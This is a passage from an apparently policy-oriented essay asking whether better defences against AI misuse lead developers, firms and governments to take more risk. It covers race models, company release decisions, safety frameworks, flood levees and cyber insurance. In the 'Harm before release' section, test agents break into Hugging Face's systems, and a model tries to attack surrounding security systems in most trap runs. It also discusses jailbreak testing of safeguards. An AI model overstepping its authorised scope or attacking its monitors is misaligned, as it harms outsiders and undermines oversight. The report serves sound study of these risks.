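Not all of the race models suggest that a complete reversal is likely. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of a related model by Trager, Bova and three colleagues, imagines a breakthrough that lets every AI company build safer systems cheaply. A few years later, the systems are as risky as before. In the *safety-performance tradeoff* model, companies trade safety against capability, and the breakthrough lets them build more capable systems at the same level of safety. Competition can lead them to use all of the improvement to increase capability.

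This compensation stops when more capability becomes too expensive to be worthwhile, a point Modeling Cooperation calls the *performance boundary*. A company at the boundary can't use a safety improvement to gain more capability, so the whole improvement reduces risk. Companies that care little about safety are probably near the boundary, while careful ones are further away. A small improvement may therefore not improve overall safety until costs fall far enough for companies to reach the boundary. Even then, a breakthrough might also help researchers invent more powerful systems, which would move the boundary and allow some compensation again.

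In some versions of the model, safety improvements increase total risk. But this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula for deciding who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Trammell's formula also makes safety work effective at every level of capability, which is a reason not to treat the fall from 61 to 47 percent in his model as a forecast. Together, these models suggest that competition could cancel much of a defence's benefit, and that a net increase in harm is possible but needs fairly special conditions.

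### An experiment on an AI race

None of these models can measure how strongly people respond, and there are few experiments on AI races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired 338 online participants, who played companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also gave a larger immediate reward, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

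Players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The risk rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a 90 percent maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45 percent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at a 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe either. Fernández Domingos and Han later added the 10 percent condition to test a prediction that lower risk would make more difference. From the second round on, after adjusting for how the race was going, players facing the two higher risks chose Unsafe somewhat less often than those facing 10 percent,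 but that difference wasn't significant either.

The rival's previous move mattered much more. In one version of the analysis, players who were level in the race and had just played Safe had about 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. The effect of race position, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe after both sides had played Safe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move.

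These findings came from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, and they warn against reading the findings as cause and effect. Each player's choices depended on what had happened earlier in the race. The participants were members of the public playing a short game, and people running an AI company may think differently.

The experiment tests the developer channel only indirectly, because players risked only their own earnings, whereas defences mainly protect outsiders. If we treat the maximum risk as the developer's share of the harm, the results are mildly reassuring, since cutting that risk from 90 to 60 percent made no detectable difference to how often people chose Unsafe. But a result that isn't significant doesn't exclude a modest effect, and players had no victims to consider. Players' response to rivals is less reassuring. If better defences persuaded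 just one company to release a risky model, its competitors might follow, even if the defences had not changed their own view of the danger.

A better test would let players choose to harm a third person, and vary how well that person was protected. It could also vary the competition, which Fernández Domingos and Han kept the same throughout. Comparing races with and without a rival would show how much of the response comes from competition.

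### Countries without defences

A company usually makes one decision about a model that people will use in many countries, and the countries won't be equally prepared.

Suppose each release does 10 units of harm in countries that can afford good defences and 5 units elsewhere, where fewer hospitals and banks depend on computers. The richer countries then build defences that cut their harm per release to 2 units, and developers respond by releasing twice as many models.

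| | Harm per release | Releases | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with new defences | 10 → 2 | 1 → 2 | 10 → 4 |
| Countries without them | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 5 → 10 |

Worldwide harm falls slightly, from 15 to 14. It falls sharply in the richer countries but doubles in the others. With three releases instead of two, worldwide harm would be 21, although the richer countries would still be better off than at the start. They might reasonably conclude from their own experience that the policy had worked.

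The example may understate the harm in poorer countries because it leaves out displacement. Attackers who find banks in rich countries harder to rob could turn to banks in poorer ones. If this raised the harm there from 5 to 6 per release, the total over two releases would be 12 instead of 10.

Developers may also respond more to defences in rich countries than to the lack of them elsewhere. The lawsuits, regulators and customers that a large AI company worries about are probably concentrated there. Harm in a country with weak courts and few paying customers may affect the company only through bad publicity or the consciences of its staff. So the defences that most encourage a release could be those that protect the people best able to hold the company to account.

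Some defences spread easily, as airport metal detectors did, and countries can install software repairs they couldn't write themselves. Many others depend on things that take years to build, such as well-staffed hospitals, reliable sanitation, engineers who can restart a power grid, and officials whom people trust in an emergency. A government that has just come to power after a civil war may have few of these, and may face armed opponents who could use a model to write propaganda in every local language. A country with little computer infrastructure may be safe from some attacks but will be slower to recover from those that succeed.

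A developer could reduce the problem by releasing a model only in countries that are ready for it. However, criminals can get around such limits, and the limits are useless once a company publishes the model's *open weights*, the trained parameters that let anyone download, modify and run it. Paying for defences in the less prepared countries before releasing the model there could also help. At a minimum, any claim that society is ready for a new model should be checked against the least prepared places the model will reach, because good defences in California are little evidence that a hospital in the Democratic Republic of Congo is protected.

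## What developers' release decisions show

Better defences can make a developer less careful only if the developer was holding something back and considers other people's preparations when deciding what to release. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed or restricted a model because it was so good at breaking into computers. Both published their reasons, and neither gave outside defences as a reason for a public release. It is harder to tell whether they would have released the same models without those defences, since a company doesn't have to mention everything that influenced it.

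### Anthropic's Mythos models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

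Anthropic instead gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Giving a model to selected users, often defenders, before or instead of the public is called *staged access*.

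In Glasswing, Anthropic held back its model so that defences could catch up. This reverses the order in the moral-hazard objection, in which defences come first and developers respond by releasing more. In the model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic attributed the restriction largely to the model's hacking skills and said it chose a few partners to "prioritize its use for cyber defense." The programmer Simon Willison, who was not among the partners, thought the risks were credible and the extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off. At least one developer therefore showed meaningful restraint for a while, contrary to the objection to Trammell's model that developers are showing none.

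On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model of the same class in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at first only Glasswing's members had access to it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

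In its launch post, Anthropic said it had spent those months improving the safeguards and that they were "now robust enough for a general release." They are mainly *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects and pass them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In an external bug bounty, which offered rewards for ways around the safeguards, no one found a universal jailbreak (a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards) in over 1,000 hours of testing. The British government's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

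Anthropic's stated reason for releasing Fable 5 was therefore capability restriction, not societal adaptation. It probably would have released the model even if Glasswing had never happened. In April, the company had made wider release depend on better safeguards in the model and had set no target for repaired software. It had also said that defending the world's computer systems might take years, but it released Fable 5 nine weeks later, four weeks before its promised public report on what Glasswing had fixed was due.

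Glasswing could still have made the decision easier, because a jailbreak does less damage if defenders have already repaired the flaws it would reveal. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. A sensible developer would take those repairs into account, whether or not it said so.

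Fable 5 is a limited test of the objection anyway, because the public did not get the most dangerous ability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the classifiers make Fable 5 perform about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. A better test will be whether Anthropic relaxes the classifiers as the world's software becomes safer. Anthropic already wants to narrow them because they sometimes block harmless requests. On 6 October 2026 it also expanded a programme that gives qualified security professionals access to its most capable models with fewer blocks. The programme now has three tiers, and Glasswing's members will move into one of them. In its short notice, Anthropic did not link the expansion to any improvement in the world's defences.

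### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI went through a similar process that summer with GPT-6 Astra. In early August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed.

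The reasons OpenAI gives in *Path to Astra* (2026) concern the model itself. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop it from taking unauthorised actions. In tests of jailbreaks aimed at hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged that these safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to meet the framework's standard for release.

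OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported this limit alongside the Critical rating. More defenders would get the features later through Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's Daybreak access programme. OpenAI called helping defenders "a central pillar of our safety approach," which is the closest either company came to including outside defences in its case for release. But OpenAI was referring to help that Astra would give defenders, not repairs they had already made. In an August statement, it had also written that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. If the release had depended on completed repairs, OpenAI would presumably have opened Daybreak Blue first and waited for results. So it would probably have released Astra at about the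 same time without those repairs.

OpenAI had to guard against both misuse and the danger that the model might attack somebody's systems without any criminal asking it to. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. If a future model did badly on such tests, OpenAI might hold it back even if nobody was likely to misuse it. Better security at a hospital might limit the damage from such a model, but it would not make the model more likely to stay within its authorised scope.

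This limits how much defences can influence releases. Suppose a company will release a model only if it expects little misuse and trusts the model to follow instructions. A defence that reduces expected misuse won't lead to a release if the company doesn't trust the model. Defences are most likely to change the decision when fear of misuse is the only reason for withholding a model, as seems to have been largely true of Mythos Preview.

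### Harm before release

A model can also harm outsiders before anyone decides to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, but not Astra.

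In Bernardi and colleagues' chain of harm, a model spreads to users before one of them misuses it. Here the harm came during development, and no criminal was involved. Hugging Face had not chosen to take part in the test. Staged access could not have protected it, because staged access does not restrict the developer's own use of a model. Hugging Face's own security was the only defence outside the developer that could have helped.

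OpenAI believes that the safeguards it was using in its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, it was taking more risk in the laboratory than with its customers, which a study of releases alone would not show. Better defences elsewhere might make developers careless about testing first, for example about how well they isolate their agents, because the public sees little of that work. There is no evidence that better defences had this effect in July.

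OpenAI's reaction afterwards is better documented. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, tightened isolation and monitoring, and held back a larger training run until 28 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites the incident and the evidence about Astra's hacking ability as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training. OpenAI also turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a trap to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

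This reaction fits the λ model, in which people take more care when they feel more of the harm they cause. If Hugging Face had quietly blocked the agents, OpenAI would have avoided most of the embarrassment and might have changed less. Defenders can reduce this problem by telling developers about failed attacks as well as successful ones.

### What safety frameworks let developers count

Anthropic's written rules have become more flexible. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risks acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. It also publishes a list of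 safety goals, though GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these are not hard commitments.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company can take its rivals into account in two ways:

- *Rivals' models.* Anthropic may argue that its own model adds little risk, given the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. It calls this a marginal risk analysis. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.
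- *Its lead over rivals.* This applies to models that could automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, however well or badly prepared the rest of the world is.

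Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already has a section on competitors. It has no section on outside defences, but its wording lets a developer take them into account. Anthropic's risk reports must cover any other considerations "material to our risk analysis." The policy also sets an outcome-based standard for models that could help create new biological weapons, under which a developer should be able to argue that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Early outbreak detection and quick vaccination make a catastrophe less likely, so a developer could cite a country's capacity for both when making that argument. Anthropic's own plan for such models includes a form of societal adaptation, giving policymakers recommendations for early detection and response.

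The policy has no threshold for hacking ability, and Anthropic said the policy was not the reason it withheld Mythos Preview. So the company's own rules did not require the most visible act of restraint that spring. If Anthropic later relaxes that restraint, outsiders will have no written threshold to judge the decision against.

Outside defences could affect OpenAI's decisions through its definition of Critical. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. If defenders made those systems much harder to break into, the same model might no longer qualify, and OpenAI could release it with weaker safeguards. That might be reasonable, since the model would be less dangerous. But critics of defences worry about this response, and it would look like an ordinary application of the rules.

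The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and met other conditions. OpenAI chose which dangers to track partly by whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so better remedies could in principle take a danger off the list. At both companies, the explicit provisions for relaxing requirements concern competitors, and outside defences matter only through more general wording.

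### Releasing models so that society adapts

Some developers argue that release itself makes society safer. Under *iterative deployment*, a company releases a series of increasingly capable models instead of waiting until it has a very powerful one. The argument goes like this:

1. People and institutions rarely prepare for dangers they have not seen.
2. A moderately capable model shows them the dangers while mistakes are still fairly cheap.
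3. They build defences, and the developer improves its safeguards.
4. Society is then better prepared for the next model than it would have been if developers had kept their work secret.

Sam Altman argued in OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI and adapt to it. This argument has no parallel in drug policy. Needle exchanges respond to existing drug use, and nobody recommends selling a new opioid so that hospitals can practise treating overdoses.

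Iterative deployment seems to help developers learn about their own safeguards. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first and improve them before releasing anything as capable as Mythos to the public. Outsiders also learn some things only from experience. For example, an employee who has seen a few convincing fraudulent emails is probably harder to fool with the next one.

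Häggström objected to the release of GPT-5 on the grounds that hardly anyone had asked the people at risk for their consent. A hospital that improves its security after an attack has learned something, but its patients were harmed in the process. The developer earns money from each release, so it has a reason to believe in iterative deployment even if the public learns little from it.

Critics can also question whether deployment is gradual enough to work. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a bigger jump in ability than most of its earlier releases, and expected AI to advance substantially within months while defenders might need years. If society takes two years to adapt to a model and a much better one appears every six months, its defenses will always be designed for old models. A mistaken release may also be hard to undo, particularly if the developer has published the model's weights.

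Staged access avoids some of these problems by letting defenders learn before criminals do. It works well for software, because a few companies can repair flaws for millions of users, as Apple can by sending an update to every iPhone. It does less for dangers that depend on ordinary people's habits, because an update can't teach a bank's customers to recognise a cloned voice. Still, staged access has succeeded in finding flaws, which weakens the case for learning about them through a general release.

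### Why the effect is hard to measure

Cohen and Einav could compare American states with and without seat-belt laws. But there are only a few leading AI developers, and they usually release a model in many countries at once, so researchers can't compare them with similar companies in a world where nobody had improved their defences.

The small number of decisions is itself a serious obstacle. Suppose a new defence raises the chance that a company releases a borderline model from 50 to 70 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 93 independent decisions made with the defence and 93 made without it. Anthropic and OpenAI together made only a handful in 2026.

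Even a clear correlation between better defences and riskier releases might not mean that the defences led to the releases. Progress in AI gives defenders better tools and developers more powerful models to release, so defences and release risk would tend to rise together anyway. Releases can also lead to better defences, which is the purpose of iterative deployment. Glasswing's members, for example, were repairing software because Anthropic expected similar models to spread.

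Researchers also can't rely on the companies' own explanations. A company has an incentive to credit its safeguards, which makes its engineering look good, rather than say that hospitals are ready for its model, which would invite people to check. Dramatic warnings can also be good advertising. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions sceptics who regard Anthropic's emphasis on safety as marketing.

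An honest company might not know that defences had influenced it. If banks became better at stopping fraud, fewer victims would complain or sue, and the company's managers might come to feel that its models caused little trouble. They would then become bolder about releasing models without discussing the banks' defences, so no published policy or internal memo would reveal the connection.

### What would count as evidence

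It would be most useful for developers to write down their release thresholds before defences improve. Suppose a company announces in January that it will release a model with a certain level of hacking ability only if it refuses at least 95 percent of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts. In June a government finishes a large programme to secure hospitals. If the company then releases a model that refuses only 85 percent, the programme may be part of the reason, but if the company waits until the model refuses 95 percent, the programme has not lowered the company's standard.

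The threshold has to specify the model's abilities and safeguards, not the expected harm. Under a rule based on expected harm, better hospital security would let a company release a riskier model without breaking the rule, and nobody could see that the company's behaviour had changed. A company that wants credit for outside defences could state separately how much credit it is taking and why.

Developers can revise their written thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic had given people the impression of being more firmly bound. A revision is still useful evidence if the company dates and explains it. Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing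 that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Someone who saw only that defences had improved at about the same time could easily have attributed the rewrite to those improvements rather than to competition.

Specific written duties also let outsiders check whether a company has met them. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic failed to publish an analysis of the model's risks when its policy required one. That argument is possible only because Anthropic had written down a duty and a deadline. Whether it is right depends partly on when the model counts as publicly deployed, since Anthropic's partners had been using it for several weeks before the April announcement.

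External reviewers could look for unpublished reasons for a release. Anthropic plans to give them private versions of its risk reports with few or no redactions. It could ask them whether the case for a release relied on any outside defence, and whether it would still hold without that defence. Anthropic currently guarantees a full external review only when a report covers a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public version omits important information. Its trust can ask for a review at other times.

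Researchers could also compare different dangers from the same model. Fable 5 has separate classifiers for hacking and biology. Suppose defenders repair most of the software flaws that AI can find, while preparations for disease outbreaks stay as they are. If Anthropic then lets through more dangerous requests about hacking but no more about biology, better software security is a plausible explanation. Competition and commercial pressure would be less likely to explain the difference, since they affect both subjects. Researchers would have to count the dangerous requests that get through, not just the total blocked, because Anthropic already plans to relax its classifiers so they stop blocking harmless requests.

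A cheaper approach would be an experiment in which people who make or advise on release decisions read a description of a fictional model and say whether to release it. Half of the descriptions, chosen at random, would mention that hospitals had recently tested their backup systems, and the rest would not mention hospitals. The experiment would have a control group, which real decisions lack, but people may be more cautious about a fictional release that earns them nothing than about a real one.

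## Whether organisations and governments relax behind defences

Organisations and governments, like developers, could respond to a defence by taking less care. A hospital that expects the government to rescue it after a cyberattack may put off securing its own computers. A government that has paid to protect hospitals may see less need to restrict the AI models that criminals could use against them.

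An attack costs the hospital money, takes up staff time and may damage its reputation, so the hospital bears more of the harm from its own neglect than an AI developer does. But its patients and the clinics that exchange records with it have no say in how much it spends on security.

### Neglect on a shared network

Criminals who break into a small supplier's email can write to an arms manufacturer from an account that its staff trust. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, ask whether firms have enough reason to pay for protection when their risk depends on what other firms do. In their first example, an airline that checks its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. For identical firms, over a wide range of costs and risks, Kunreuther and Heal find two stable outcomes, one where every firm invests in protection and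 one where none does.

A small example shows why. Two firms share a network. Protection costs each firm c, and a break-in costs it L. An unprotected firm has a chance p of a break-in through its own weaknesses. An unprotected partner adds a chance q of a break-in that spreads across the network, which the firm's own protection can't stop. A firm can suffer the loss only once. If its partner is protected, the firm protects itself when

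c < pL

If its partner is unprotected, it does so only when

c < p(1 − q)L

The threshold is lower when a firm's partner is unprotected, because the firm gains less from its own precautions if it may lose everything through the partner anyway.

With L = 1,000, p = q = 0.2 and c = 180, protection is worth buying at up to 200 if the other firm is protected, but only up to 160 if it isn't. If each firm expects the other to buy protection, both do, and each pays 180. If neither expects it, both stay unprotected, and each has an expected loss of 360. With ten unprotected partners, protection would be worth buying only if it cost less than about 21, which fits Kunreuther and Heal's finding that the incentive can approach zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

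Now suppose that both firms are protected, and the government tries to help them. The table leaves out what its measures cost to run.

| Public measure | What the firms do | Expected cost per firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both stay protected | 180 |
| A fund repays a quarter of any loss | Neither stays protected | 360, of which the fund pays 90 |
| Police work halves both p and q | Neither stays protected | 190 |
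| A barrier between the networks cuts q to 0.05 | Both stay protected | 180 |

The fund doubles the total cost because the firms give up protection that was only just worth buying. The police halve the chance of an attack, but the firms' costs rise slightly. If the firms had started out unprotected, the same police work would have cut each one's expected loss from 360 to 190. As with developers, the response is a problem only if the firms were already taking some precautions.

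The barrier, by contrast, raises the lower threshold from 160 to 190, so each firm now has a reason to protect itself whatever its partner does. If neither had been protected before, both would now buy protection. Public defences can therefore make organisations more careful, particularly if they stop one organisation's neglect from ruining another's efforts.

### Building behind levees

Researchers have better measurements of how people respond to public protection against floods than against cyberattacks. When a levee keeps floodwater off the land behind it, people may build more houses there, which engineers and geographers call the levee effect.

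*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compared house-building in areas behind new levees with house-building in areas without them, allowing for lasting differences between places. New levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50 percent. The effect weakened over time but was still visible decades later.

This does not mean that half of the protection was lost. Suppose a floodplain has 1,000 houses and would gain 20 a year without a levee but 30 a year with one. After 20 years it would have 1,600 houses with the levee, instead of 1,400. Total expected damage is still lower with the levee if it cuts the expected damage to each house by more than an eighth. And without the levee, some of the extra houses would have been built elsewhere, perhaps on another floodplain.

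The averages don't show that a levee changes which floods do the damage. A levee designed for a flood with a one-in-fifty chance of happening each year prevents the frequent small floods, but it won't stop a one-in-a-hundred flood from hitting 1,600 houses. The losses from that flood can be as large as they would have been without the levee, or larger. Defences against AI misuse could have a similar effect if they block most ordinary attacks and organisations then move more of their work onto the systems those defences protect.

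*Levees* (Vinnakota and Ziff, 2023) tracked American households' flood insurance policies before and after the construction of 165 levees, and found that construction reduced take-up by 20 percent. A new levee affects the price of insurance, and the rule that makes some homeowners buy it, only once the Federal Emergency Management Agency certifies, or "accredits", the levee. Accreditation made no further difference to take-up, perhaps because lower prices encourage people to insure while the relaxed rule lets them stop.

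The 20 percent fall therefore seems to reflect what homeowners thought about their own risk. Many may have judged it correctly, since insurance is worth less when a home is less likely to flood, but others may have thought the levee made them completely safe. Vinnakota and Ziff cite qualitative research in which homeowners systematically misunderstood the risk that remains behind a levee. They estimate that households spent $1.9 billion less on insurance in total. Their paper is a draft, and its sample may not be typical because only about a quarter of the levees in the national database have a construction date.

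A household without flood insurance mainly risks its own savings, along with taxpayers' money if they fund disaster aid, and doesn't make the house next door more likely to flood. A hospital that neglects its computer security can expose every clinic connected to it, so the same fall in precautions would harm third parties more than it would with flood insurance.

The levee effect also depends on what else the government does. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combined records of thousands of American levees with about 70 years of annual land-use data. After a levee went up, urban growth accelerated more in the protected floodplain than in the surrounding area, though growth slowed in some counties. Governments may build levees where they already expect a town to expand, so the levees may not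 have caused all of the difference. Ding, Lin and colleagues suggest that regulation and legislation have since gradually reversed the effect. If they are right, a government can protect a place and also limit the risks that people take because of the protection.

### Cyber insurance and security

The closest evidence on organisations that AI criminals might attack comes from cyber insurance. Insurance can make attacks more profitable by raising the ransoms that victims pay, but that doesn't show whether insured firms neglect their own security.

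Organisations could have a reason to relax if insurance and tax deductions cover much of what an attack costs them. In 2013, criminals stole the data of 40 million customers from Target, an American retailer. According to Oyima-Antseleve (2023), in *Ahead of the Breach*, the attack initially cost Target $252 million, but insurance paid $90 million of that and tax deductions saved another $57 million. The remaining $105 million was a tiny fraction of a year's sales. A manager who looked only at this figure might decide that stronger security was not worth the expense, even though criminals would still have the customers' data.

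*Insurance may affect whether a firm puts its effort in before or after a breach.* *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* compares a firm's choices with and without insurance in a theoretical model. In most cases, insurance leads the firm to do less to prevent a breach but more to limit the damage afterwards. A quick response can help a hospital's patients by getting its appointment system working again, but it does much less for an arms manufacturer whose secret files have already been sent abroad.

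In an unpublished study, Oyima-Antseleve found that insured firms often had riskier profiles and were more prone to attacks, and concluded that companies were buying insurance instead of better defences. The study used outside security ratings of the companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, from October 2022 to October 2023. The ratings run from A to F and cover such things as how quickly a company installs software patches. According to the ratings company's own analysis, a company rated F is 13.8 times more likely to be breached than one rated A.

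Oyima-Antseleve notes that this pattern could result from moral hazard or from *adverse selection*, in which the firms that buy insurance are those that already expect trouble. Seat belts posed the same difficulty, since people were more likely to wear them where the roads were dangerous. Researchers would need to compare firms over time to tell whether they became careless after buying insurance or bought it because they were already vulnerable.

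The insurance broker Marsh and the University of St. Gallen made such a comparison, which Marsh describes in *MythBusters*. They used more than a decade of records from Marsh clients with annual revenues below $1 billion. They grouped firms whose risk had followed similar trends, then compared those that bought cyber insurance with those that didn't. They found no evidence that buying it increased the chance of a ransomware attack.

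This is also mildly reassuring about precautions, because a firm that neglected its security would probably suffer more successful attacks. But the study did not measure precautions directly. Marsh also earns money from selling insurance, and its headline that insurance "doesn't change your risk" overstates the result, since the study only failed to find an increase. Some carelessness could also have gone undetected if insurers' security requirements offset it.

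Insurers say those requirements are considerable. The Geneva Association (2026), which represents insurers, cites a survey in which 76 percent of companies had increased their cybersecurity spending to apply for cover. In another, about 96 percent had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Security companies, which sell the products insurers ask for, ran both surveys. Buying a product to satisfy an insurer also doesn't prove that the firm maintains it once the policy begins.

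Insured firms also still bear part of the cost of an incident. Average payouts to small and medium-sized businesses in the United States, Canada and Britain cover nearly 70 percent of it. Managers may be careless for reasons other than insurance. *The Current State of Cyber Insurance and Regulation* (Erkan-Barlow and Wells-Dietel, 2023), a literature review, finds that they have an incentive to put off security spending to meet investors' earnings expectations. An insurer that makes such a firm upgrade its systems may leave it more careful than it was without insurance.

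It is less clear whether insurers can enforce their requirements. EconoFact's *How Much Do Cybersecurity Breaches Really Cost and Why Does It Matter?* argues that insurers don't know which precautions to demand and often rely on questionnaires instead of checking a firm's technical protections. The Geneva Association describes more active methods, such as scanning customers' networks for known flaws and hiring specialists to try to break in. A firm will find it harder to relax if it has to pass a scan every year than if it only has to fill in a questionnaire.

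The evidence is inconclusive on whether cyber insurance makes firms less careful on average. But it suggests that the terms of the insurance affect how careful firms are, which is useful for governments designing defences against AI misuse.

### Defences that reward precautions

Some defences take the place of an organisation's own precautions. A public fund that repays every victim of AI-assisted fraud, even those who had not installed basic software updates, gives banks and companies less reason to install them. A promise to restore any hospital's records at public expense has the same effect on hospitals.

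Other defences reward organisations for being careful. An insurer can lower the deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays, for firms that follow its security advice. The Swiss insurer Helvetia refers small businesses to a company that spends two days looking for ways into their systems. Firms that fix the weaknesses it finds may get cheaper or more generous cover. A public compensation fund could use similar terms, such as paying in full only if a bank had used agreed fraud checks.

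Other defences work only if the organisation does its part. A free software patch, for example, protects an organisation only after someone installs it. But because it makes protection cheaper, it should lead more organisations to protect themselves. In the two-firm example, if a subsidy cut the cost of protection from 180 to 150, each firm would buy it even if its partner didn't.

Conditions can exclude the organisations that most need help. A rural clinic that can't afford the required upgrades might lose its cover and still give attackers a way into a larger hospital's network. A government would do better to pay for the first upgrade and then require the clinic to maintain it.

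Private insurers may also ignore harm to people who aren't their customers. If criminals steal a manufacturer's files through a supplier's account, the supplier's insurer cares only about the supplier's claims. The Geneva Association describes academic proposals for contracts that would reward firms for security that also protects their partners, but says these have not yet been used commercially. For now, protecting those partners probably requires regulation, or customers who insist on decent security from suppliers.

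### Whether defences weaken support for restriction

Governments face pressure to restrict AI when people see it do harm. If a defence works, fewer people see that harm. Suppose a hospital's backups let it recover within an hour from an AI-assisted attack. The patients are safe, but the attack never reaches the news, so a politician who wants stricter rules for developers has one less example to cite.

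Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that many researchers expect strict and costly measures to become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near misses. If they are right, a defence that contains small incidents could delay rules that would have prevented a large one. The remedy is to report contained incidents, rather than leave hospitals exposed so that voters learn from the damage.

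Defences could also have the opposite effect on public opinion. A national programme to prepare hospitals for AI-assisted attacks shows voters that the government takes the danger seriously. Someone who had never thought about such attacks might become more willing to restrict the models that make them possible.

Even if defences do reduce support for a restriction, that can be a sensible response. Suppose misuse of a model would do 100 units of harm, and restricting the model would prevent 40 percent of the harm but lose society 25 units of benefits. Without defences, the restriction prevents 40 units of harm, which outweighs the lost benefits. If defences halve the harm, the restriction prevents only 20 units, which doesn't. A government could then reasonably drop the restriction, and harm would still be lower than before, at 50 units instead of 60.

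If the restriction prevented 60 percent of the harm, it would still be worth keeping, because it would prevent 30 of the remaining 50 units at a cost of 25. A government that dropped it would let harm rise from 40 units to 50, when keeping both the restriction and the defence would have cut it to 20. In general, if a defence leads a government to abandon a restriction, harm rises only if the restriction was preventing a larger share of the harm than the defence does. Even a decision that makes sense overall can be unfair to the victims, because the people who gain from wider use of a model may not be the people it harms.

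#### Climate policy and public opinion

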